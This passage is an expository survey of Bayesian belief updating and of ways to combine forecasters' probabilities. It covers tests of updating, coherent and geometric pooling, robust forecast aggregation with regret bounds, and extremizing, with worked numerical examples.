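Careless reporting can have a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster's reports are randomly five percentage points too high or too low. Each change between two reports then adds an average of 0.005 to the squared movement, so ten changes add 0.05. For someone who starts at 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.24, this alone produces an excess of about 20 percent. Rounding to the nearest tenth can matter too, because it turns a move from 0.74 to 0.76 into a jump from 0.7 to 0.8. Augenblick and Rabin find that reasonably small errors and rounding have little effect on their statistic. They find that very large errors can bias it upwards, but argue that random error on that scale may itself be a failure of Bayesian updating.

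Sampling error is hard to assess when the movements are tiny, because even a large dataset may by chance contain none of the rare big jumps that would balance them. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the average only when the total squared movement is at least 3.

The test also misses some errors. Someone who always moves from 1/2 to 3/4 passes, because both sides equal 1/16, although no Bayesian with a true model could expect to move up every time. The test also doesn't compare people with each other. If Ada stays at 2/3 and Ben at 1/3 until the outcome is known, both pass up to that point, even though they have no common prior.

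The test doesn't work for forecasts of a quantity such as tonnes of copper unless people also report how uncertain they are. An expected value that keeps jumping between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very surprising if the quantity must be 0 or 1, but not if it can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

### When the experimenter supplies the evidence

In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell people the prior and the accuracy of each signal, which makes it harder to attribute their beliefs to a false model. Sarnoff (2025) did this in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, using a standard task in which people guess which of two states is true. In the main treatments, both states were equally likely at the start. People received four independent signals and reported a probability after each one. Each signal was right 60 percent of the time for some people and 80 percent for others.

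Bayes' rule implies that the order of the signals shouldn't matter. If each signal is 60 percent accurate, three signals for one state and one against it should lead to a belief of 0.69, whether the conflicting signal comes first or last. Most people passed this test, but between a quarter and a third didn't. In this group, beliefs were between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. Many of them ended up favouring the state that most signals pointed against.

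Sarnoff also tested *prior sufficiency*, the requirement that a person's next belief depend only on their current belief and the new signal, not on how they reached their current belief. The same people also did one-step tasks, in which Sarnoff gave them a prior and a single signal. If prior sufficiency holds, someone who reached 0.7 after two signals should respond to the third just as they would if told that the prior was 0.7.

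People failed this test whether or not the order of the signals affected them. Those it didn't affect reported beliefs that were up to 15 percentage points more extreme during a sequence than in the matching one-step task, which was roughly the effect of an additional signal.

In another comparison, one group started at 0.5 and received a signal that was 60 percent accurate, while a second group was told that the prior was 0.6. Both groups then received the same further signals. People in the first group who had correctly moved to 0.6 still ended up with more extreme beliefs than the second group, which suggests that the earlier difference didn't arise only because the two tasks looked unlike each other.

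Sarnoff suggests that people judge by their overall tally of signals instead of updating their last belief. Two signals for a state and one against it provide the same evidence as a single signal for it. But even after allowing for the one-step answers, beliefs were 4 to 10 percentage points higher in the second half of a sequence, when people had seen more signals for the same net evidence.

These tests rely on people believing what the experimenter tells them. Someone who suspects that the true state might change between signals has good reason to give more weight to the latest signal, which could explain some of the order effects.

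Uncertainty about the signals' accuracy is less helpful to a defender. Suppose someone thinks the signals all have the same accuracy, which is equally likely to be 60 or 80 percent. Two signals for the same state raise this person's belief in that state to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.91. If they had been given a prior of 0.83 instead, one signal would have raised it to 0.92. This violates prior sufficiency, but the belief formed during the sequence is less extreme, whereas Sarnoff found the opposite.

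A defender could offer a better explanation, which is that people trust signals they have seen more than a prior they have only been told about. If someone hears that the prior is 0.7 but treats it as 0.65, a new signal will leave them with a less extreme belief than if they had reached 0.7 themselves. An experimenter could test this by generating the prior in front of people, in the spirit of Shmaya and Yariv's advice.

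## What combined belief do the individual beliefs support?

Suppose Ada and Ben both put the probability of high copper demand at 2/3, and an investor knows that they started from a common prior of 1/2. The investor wants a *pooled belief*, a single probability computed from several people's probabilities. The natural choice is the probability of high demand given that Ada and Ben both hold these beliefs. But that probability depends on how their evidence is related, which the investor can't tell from the prior and their two beliefs.

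| How Ada's and Ben's evidence is related | Both at 2/3 and state high | Both at 2/3 and state low | Pooled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read the same report | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| They read separate reports with independent errors | 4/18 | 1/18 | 4/5 |
| They read separate reports that are never both wrong | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one of them has proof whenever the state is high | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

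By Bayes' rule, each pooled belief is the first probability in its row divided by the sum of the two. The first three rows use the earlier reports that are right two times in three.

In the last row, if demand will be high, the office tosses a coin to decide whether Ada or Ben gets proof of this, and tells the other "perhaps". If demand will be low, the office tells both of them "perhaps" a quarter of the time, and otherwise sends both of them proof. Each person hears "perhaps" half the time in the high state and a quarter of the time in the low state, so someone who hears it gives high demand a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If both say 2/3, neither has proof, which can happen only if demand will be low.

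The same thing happens if there is some smaller probability e that the state is low and both people are at 2/3, and, for each person, a probability 2e that they are at 2/3 while the other is certain of the high state. A belief of 2/3 is then correct, because 2e / (2e + e) = 2/3. In all other cases, the office can send proof to both.

The pooled belief can also be anything between 0 and 1. The office can choose any chance of high demand for the occasions when both people believe 2/3. If that chance is below 2/3, the office adds occasions when one person believes 2/3 and the other has proof of high demand, until each person's belief of 2/3 is right on average. If the chance is above 2/3, the office adds occasions when the other person has proof of low demand instead. This works for any two beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, so the prior and the two beliefs alone don't limit the pooled belief.

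A long record of both people's beliefs narrows the range of possible pooled beliefs. The investor can find this range with the same linear program that tests for a common prior. For example, if the record matches the second row, the pooled belief when both people's beliefs are 2/3 could be anything from 3/5 to 1.

### Which formulas can be right?

*Coherent combination of experts' opinions* defines an expert as someone who started with the same prior as the decision maker and now knows at least as much. A decision maker who hears from only one expert should adopt that expert's probability. With two experts, a pooling formula is coherent if it always gives the correct posterior probability under some information structure.

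The plain average is coherent only if the experts never disagree. Let x be Ada's belief and y Ben's, and suppose that (x + y)/2 is always the right pooled belief. Ada is right on average, so over the occasions when her belief is x, the average of (x + y)/2 must be x. Ben's average belief on those occasions must therefore also be x. By the same argument, Ada's average belief over the occasions when Ben's belief is y must be y. The average of xy then equals both the average of x² and the average of y², so the average of (x − y)² is zero.

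Many people use a weighted average that includes the prior p:

w_1 x + w_2 y + w_0 p, with w_1 + w_2 + w_0 = 1.

Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera prove that these weights can't all be positive. When Ada is at x, the formula must give x on average, so Ben's average distance from the prior must be (1 − w_1)/w_2 times hers. Likewise, her average distance from the prior must be (1 − w_2)/w_1 times his. The product of these two slopes is the squared correlation between their beliefs, which is at most 1. If w_1 and w_2 are positive, this means

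(1 − w_1)(1 − w_2) ≤ w_1 w_2,

which simplifies to w_0 ≤ 0. Both beliefs already contain the prior, so the formula has to subtract some of it to avoid counting it twice.

In Aumann's coin example, Ada and Ben start by regarding every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once. If both see heads, each gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Together they have seen two heads in two tosses, which makes the chance 3/4. The coherent formula here is 3x/4 + 3y/4 − p/2, and it gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. The answer would be 4/5 if the two tosses were independent given the result of the next one, but they aren't, because all three depend on the coin's bias.

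If Ada's belief tells her nothing about Ben's, a coherent formula for their combined belief is x + y − p, where x and y are their individual beliefs and p is the common prior. With a prior of 1/2, two beliefs of 2/3 give a combined belief of 5/6.

Another common method is to average log odds, where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* finds that in a model with normally distributed signals, the weights on the two experts and the prior again can't all be positive. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera conjecture that this holds for a wide family of such formulas. They also find that if the experts' beliefs vary smoothly (their joint distribution has a density), there is a coherent formula that always gives 0 or 1. So the experts' two probabilities together could determine whether something is true,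 even if each expert is always unsure.

The published discussion of the paper includes several objections to its definition of an expert. Cooke, who worked with experts' probabilities every day, could not recall a real case where a shared prior was plausible. French pointed out that the greatest benefit in practice seems to come from combining forecasts based on quite different models, such as Keynesian and monetarist economics, and the definition excludes these. Genest and Schervish had found ten years earlier that the weights could all be positive, because they didn't assume that a decision maker would adopt a single expert's probability unchanged. The negative weight therefore results from the common prior and doesn't apply to every group of advisers.

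### Pooling independent information

Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7. A sensible answer is 0.7 if they all have the same information, but if their information differs, the answer depends on the prior probability they started with.

Suppose n people have a common prior and their evidence is independent given the state. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the *likelihood ratio* of their evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is in the high state than in the low state. The likelihood ratio is therefore the person's posterior odds divided by their prior odds. For independent evidence we can multiply these ratios together, so

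pooled odds = prior odds × (odds_1 / prior odds) × … × (odds_n / prior odds)

= (prior odds)^(1 − n) × odds_1 × … × odds_n.

Three people who each assign a probability of 0.7 have odds of 7/3 each, and the product of their odds is 343/27, or about 12.7. The pooled belief depends on the prior as follows.

| Common prior | Prior odds | Pooled odds | Pooled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.927 |
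| 0.7 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.443 |

For the same individual beliefs, a higher prior leads to a lower pooled belief. If three people started at 0.8 and are now at 0.7, each has seen evidence against the hypothesis. Three such pieces of evidence, if independent, make the hypothesis less likely than not.

Dietrich points out that nobody has to describe their evidence, which may be too complex or personal to explain. A juror who notices something about a defendant's smile only has to report a probability before and after noticing it. With more than two hypotheses, the pooled probability of each one is proportional to the product of everyone's probabilities for it, divided by its prior probability to the power n − 1, where n is the number of people.

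People can also apply the rule when their priors differ. Dietrich, unlike Harsanyi, thinks rational people can have different priors. Each person's likelihood ratio is then their posterior odds divided by their own prior odds, and the group multiplies all these ratios by odds based on a collective prior. The group accepts each person's interpretation of their own evidence, since nobody else has seen it.

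Suppose Ada moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and Ben moves from 0.8 to 0.7. Her evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 and his multiplies them by 7/12, so together they multiply the odds by 49/36. The group also needs a collective prior, and one option Dietrich defends is the geometric average of the two priors. The priors have odds of 1 and 4, which gives collective odds of 2. The pooled odds are 2 × 49/36, or about 2.7, so the pooled belief is 0.73, although both people are at 0.7.

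The rule counts shared evidence twice. Suppose Ada and Ben start at 1/2 and both read one report that says "high" and is right two times in three. Each then reads a separate, equally accurate report that also says "high", and ends up at 4/5. With a prior of 1/2, the rule gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16, or a pooled belief of 0.94. But there are only three reports, and each doubles the odds, so the correct odds are 8, or a belief of 0.89. The rule gives this answer if the prior is instead the belief after the shared report, 2/3, because it then divides by the prior odds of 2 to get 16/2 = 8. Dietrich defines the prior this way, as what people believe given their shared information.

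Sometimes nobody knows how much evidence people share. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) describe two people who both estimate that a coin will land heads with probability 0.3. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. The group's estimate is 0.3 whether they watched different tosses, for a total of 33 heads in 110, or Beatrice's tosses were among Ahmed's, for a total of 30 in 100.

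The amount of evidence behind an estimate affects how far new evidence moves it. If ten more tosses all land heads and the group's estimate follows the observed frequency, it rises from 33 in 110 to 43 in 120, or 0.36. A group that had seen only Beatrice's ten tosses would move from 3 in 10 to 13 in 20, or 0.65. Babic and colleagues therefore recommend combining people's evidence instead of their probabilities, but they admit that someone who has only the forecasts can't do this.

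### Limiting the worst case

Someone who has only the forecasts can combine them with a formula that will not do too badly under any plausible information structure. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measure the error of a pooled belief f by its squared distance from the outcome, (f − ω)², where ω is again 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state. They compare the expected error with that of an imaginary observer who knows the information structure and sees everyone's signals. The difference between the two expected errors, called the *regret*, equals the average squared distance between f and the observer's belief.

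If any information structure is possible, no formula can guarantee a regret below 1/4. For example, suppose Ada and Ben each toss a fair coin in private, and the state is high exactly when the results differ. Each always gives the high state a probability of 1/2, but someone who saw both coins would know the state. The investor can do no better than say 1/2, which is off by 1/2 every time and gives a regret of 1/4. Always saying 1/2 guarantees a regret of at most 1/4 under any information structure, so using the forecasts gives no advantage in the worst case.

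The investor can do much better if one forecaster knows everything the other knows, even if the investor doesn't know which one it is. A plain average has a regret of up to 1/16, or 0.0625, which occurs when one forecaster knows the state and the other stays at 1/2, so the average is always 1/4 away from the truth. Following whichever forecaster is further from 1/2 can be even worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the less informed forecaster may have the more extreme belief.

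Arieli and colleagues find the best possible formula for this case. It weights a belief x in proportion to 1/(x(1 − x)), which gives more weight to beliefs nearer 0 or 1. If the two beliefs are more than 0.4 apart, it uses the square roots of these weights. For beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the formula gives 0.82, while their average is 0.75. Its regret is at most (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225.

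To show that no formula can guarantee less, they construct a case where, about 23.6% of the time, the two beliefs are roughly 0.19 and 0.81. The better informed person is then equally likely to hold either belief, so the best answer is 1/2. That answer is about 0.309 away from the better informed person's belief, which contributes 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225, to the average squared distance.

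If the two forecasters' signals are independent given the state, Dietrich's rule would give the right answer, but it requires the prior, which the investor doesn't know. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two forecasts as a guess for the prior. When both forecasts are 2/3, the guess is also 2/3, so the pooled belief stays at 2/3. This method's regret is at most 0.0260, and adjusting the guess slightly lowers that bound to 0.0250.

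Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) almost close the gap in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. They give an explicit formula based on log odds, which had a worst-case regret of 0.022599 in their numerical search. They also study a harder case in which the underlying state affects the chance of an outcome but doesn't determine it, as when the state of the atmosphere makes rain more or less likely, and the investor doesn't know the two possible chances.

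| What the investor knows about two forecasters | Lowest regret that a formula can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| One knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 |
| Their signals are independent given the state | Between 0.02254 and 0.02260 |
| The same, but the state only affects the chance of the outcome | Between 0.0234 and 0.0255 |

It helps to know how often each forecaster gives each forecast. In the third case, the investor can work out the prior, because by the martingale condition it equals a forecaster's average forecast. Dietrich's rule then gives the right answer and the regret is zero. In the second case, the investor can tell from the two distributions who is better informed, so the regret is zero there too. Chen and colleagues show that this information doesn't solve the other two problems. In the first case, the regret can still be 0.25, as in the example with two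 coins.

Having more forecasters does not necessarily make the problem easier. Arieli and colleagues prove that with n forecasters whose signals are independent given the state and equally informative, no formula can guarantee a regret below 1/4 − 3√(log n / n). For very large groups, even the best formula's worst case is therefore almost as bad as always saying 1/2.

The same beliefs can support opposite conclusions under different priors. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd put probability 3/4 on the high state and the rest put 1/4 on it. If everyone started at 1/2, the state must be high, because in the low state most of the crowd would be at 1/4. But if everyone started at 0.7, nine people in ten would be at 3/4 on average, and the share would fall to three quarters only in the low state. Learning the prior could therefore take an investor from having no idea which state it is to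 identifying it almost perfectly.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, get more encouraging results by ruling out cases like the two coins, where each signal is useless alone but together they determine the answer. They require, roughly, that a signal be less useful to someone who already has others, and they call the exact version of this condition *projective substitutes*. They also measure a formula's success differently, by how much it improves on the prior as a share of the improvement that someone with all the signals could make.

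| Forecasters | Follow one at random | Average them | Upper limit for any formula that doesn't use the prior | Average, then move away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

The figures for following forecasters, averaging them and moving away from the prior are the shares that these methods guarantee. For an investor who doesn't know the prior, averaging is the best possible method with two forecasters and close to the best with larger groups. An investor who knows the prior can do better by *extremizing*, which means moving the average further from the prior. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, the prior is the historical economic growth rate of 3 percent, and three models predict 3.5, 1.5 and −1 percent. Their average is 1.33 percent, which is 1.67 points below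 the prior. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 widens that gap to 2.5 points, so the forecast becomes 0.5 percent.

The best factor depends on how the forecasters' evidence is related. If Ada and Ben both give a probability of 2/3 and the prior is 1/2, the right factor is 1 if they read the same report and 1.8 if they read separate reports with independent errors. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor is a compromise between such cases and approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows.

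Under a weaker form of diminishing returns, no method guarantees a larger share of the possible improvement than following one forecaster at random. Averaging still minimizes worst-case regret. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) gives this regret for n forecasters as (n − 1)/(4n), which is 1/8 for two people and approaches 1/4 for large groups. The upper bound follows from Neyman and Roughgarden's measure. Averaging secures at least 1/n of the possible improvement, so it misses at most (n − 1)/n of it, and the possible improvement is at most 1/4 for quantities between 0 and 1.

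### Does the pooled belief follow Bayes' rule?

If the investor knows the information structure, the pooled belief is an ordinary conditional probability and follows Bayes' rule as new evidence arrives. A belief pooled by a fixed formula that uses only people's current beliefs may not follow Bayes' rule. Suppose Ada assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to falling, steady and rising demand, and Ben assigns 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Both then learn that demand will not rise.

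If the investor averages first, the pooled belief is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and ruling out rising demand raises the probability of falling demand to 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. If Ada and Ben update first, their probabilities of falling demand are 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.625. The results differ because Ada gave the news a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it only 0.4, so updating the average gives Ada's new belief twice the weight of Ben's instead of equal weight.

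*Geometric pooling* avoids this problem. For each state, we take the square root of the product of the two probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Before the news, the square roots for falling and steady demand are √0.12 and 0.2, a ratio of √3 to 1. After the news, Ada considers falling demand three times as likely as steady demand and Ben considers them equally likely, so the ratio is √(3 × 1), which is again √3. The pooled probability of falling demand after the news is therefore 0.634, whether we pool or update first.

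*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows how a group that averages its beliefs can be guaranteed to lose money. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone thinks the success of one factory is independent of the success of the other. A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Everyone gives this a probability of 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,600, so the board accepts.

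Suppose the anvil factory then fails. The stockbroker offers a second bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for this is 1/2, which makes the bet worth $18,500, so the board accepts again. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. If the anvil factory succeeds instead, the stockbroker can make the same profit with a bet on the balloon factory's success. The stockbroker could not have guaranteed a profit from any single board member, because each would have refused the second bet in one of these two cases. If the board had updated its original average by Bayes' rule, it would have given the second bet a 4/9 chance of winning and refused it.

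Russell and colleagues then ask which other rules always follow Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing. They prove two impossibility results, both for groups of at least two people, problems with at least three states, and rules that have to work for any beliefs people might hold.

If a group's probability for a claim depends only on its members' probabilities for that claim, the group can follow Bayes' rule only by copying the same member every time. This is because a group that follows Bayes' rule must rule out whatever all its members have ruled out. Earlier work had shown that, among rules that look at one claim at a time, only weighted averages do this, and a weighted average follows Bayes' rule only if one member has all the weight.

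The second result is that no rule for combining beliefs can update by Bayes' rule, treat all people alike, treat all states alike and adopt any probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose Ada gives three states the probabilities (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and Ben gives them (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Both give the middle state 2/7, so the group must too. By symmetry, the group gives the other two states 5/14 each. If everyone then learns that the third state is false, the group's probability for the first state becomes 5/9 by Bayes' rule. But Ada now gives the remaining states (2/3, 1/3) and Ben gives them (1/3, 2/3), so by symmetry the group must give the first state 1/2.

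Geometric pooling does not meet the last requirement. In this example it assigns each state a probability of 1/3, although both people assign the middle state 2/7. It also fails if each state has been ruled out by somebody, since the product of the probabilities is then zero for every state.

*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) proves that averaging still follows Bayes' rule when the evidence concerns only claims to which everyone already gives the same positive probability. In its example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions. They disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies, and give probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to both claims being true. If they learn that the first claim is true, their probabilities for the second become 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, which average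 0.67. Averaging before updating gives the same result, because the average probability that both claims are true is 0.467, and 0.467/0.7 is also 0.67.

The same holds for Ada and Ben's beliefs of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). They disagree about the probability of rising demand, so when they got news about it, the result depended on whether they averaged before or after updating. But they agree that steady demand has a probability of 0.2. If they learn that demand won't be steady, falling demand gets a probability of 1/2 in either order. Gordienko and colleagues also show that this works when people learn several agreed claims one after another, provided that they agree on the probabilities of these claims being true together.

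In *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, Dietrich (2016) argues that a group should also follow Bayes' rule when only some members learn something, because evidence is just as true when only one person has it. Suppose Ada learns that demand won't rise but Ben doesn't. The average of their probabilities still gives rising demand 0.3, although Ada knows it is impossible. Geometric pooling rules out a rise and gives falling demand a probability of 0.634, just as it does when both learn the news.

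Dietrich proves that only weighted geometric pooling meets this stronger requirement, given two mild conditions. The group must consider all states equally likely if every member does, and small changes in members' beliefs must not cause sudden jumps in the group's. For each state, the rule raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. The weights must be positive but needn't add up to 1.

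This freedom disappears when the evidence doesn't rule out any of the states people have beliefs about. For example, a report on copper that is right two times in three only doubles or halves the odds. If Ada and Ben both start at 1/2 and read the same "high" report, weighted geometric pooling multiplies the group's odds by 2 to the power w_1 + w_2. The group should reach 2/3, so the weights must add up to 1. But if they read separate "high" reports with independent errors, the group should reach 4/5, so the weights must add up to 2.

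No fixed weights work in both situations. Ada and Ben each assign a probability of 2/3 in both, so the group can't tell from their current beliefs which weights to use. Dietrich's earlier rule can handle both situations because it also uses their priors. If they read the same report, it becomes shared information and moves the prior to 2/3, so the pooled odds are 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. If they read separate reports, the prior stays at 1/2 and the pooled odds are 2 × 2 / 1 = 4.
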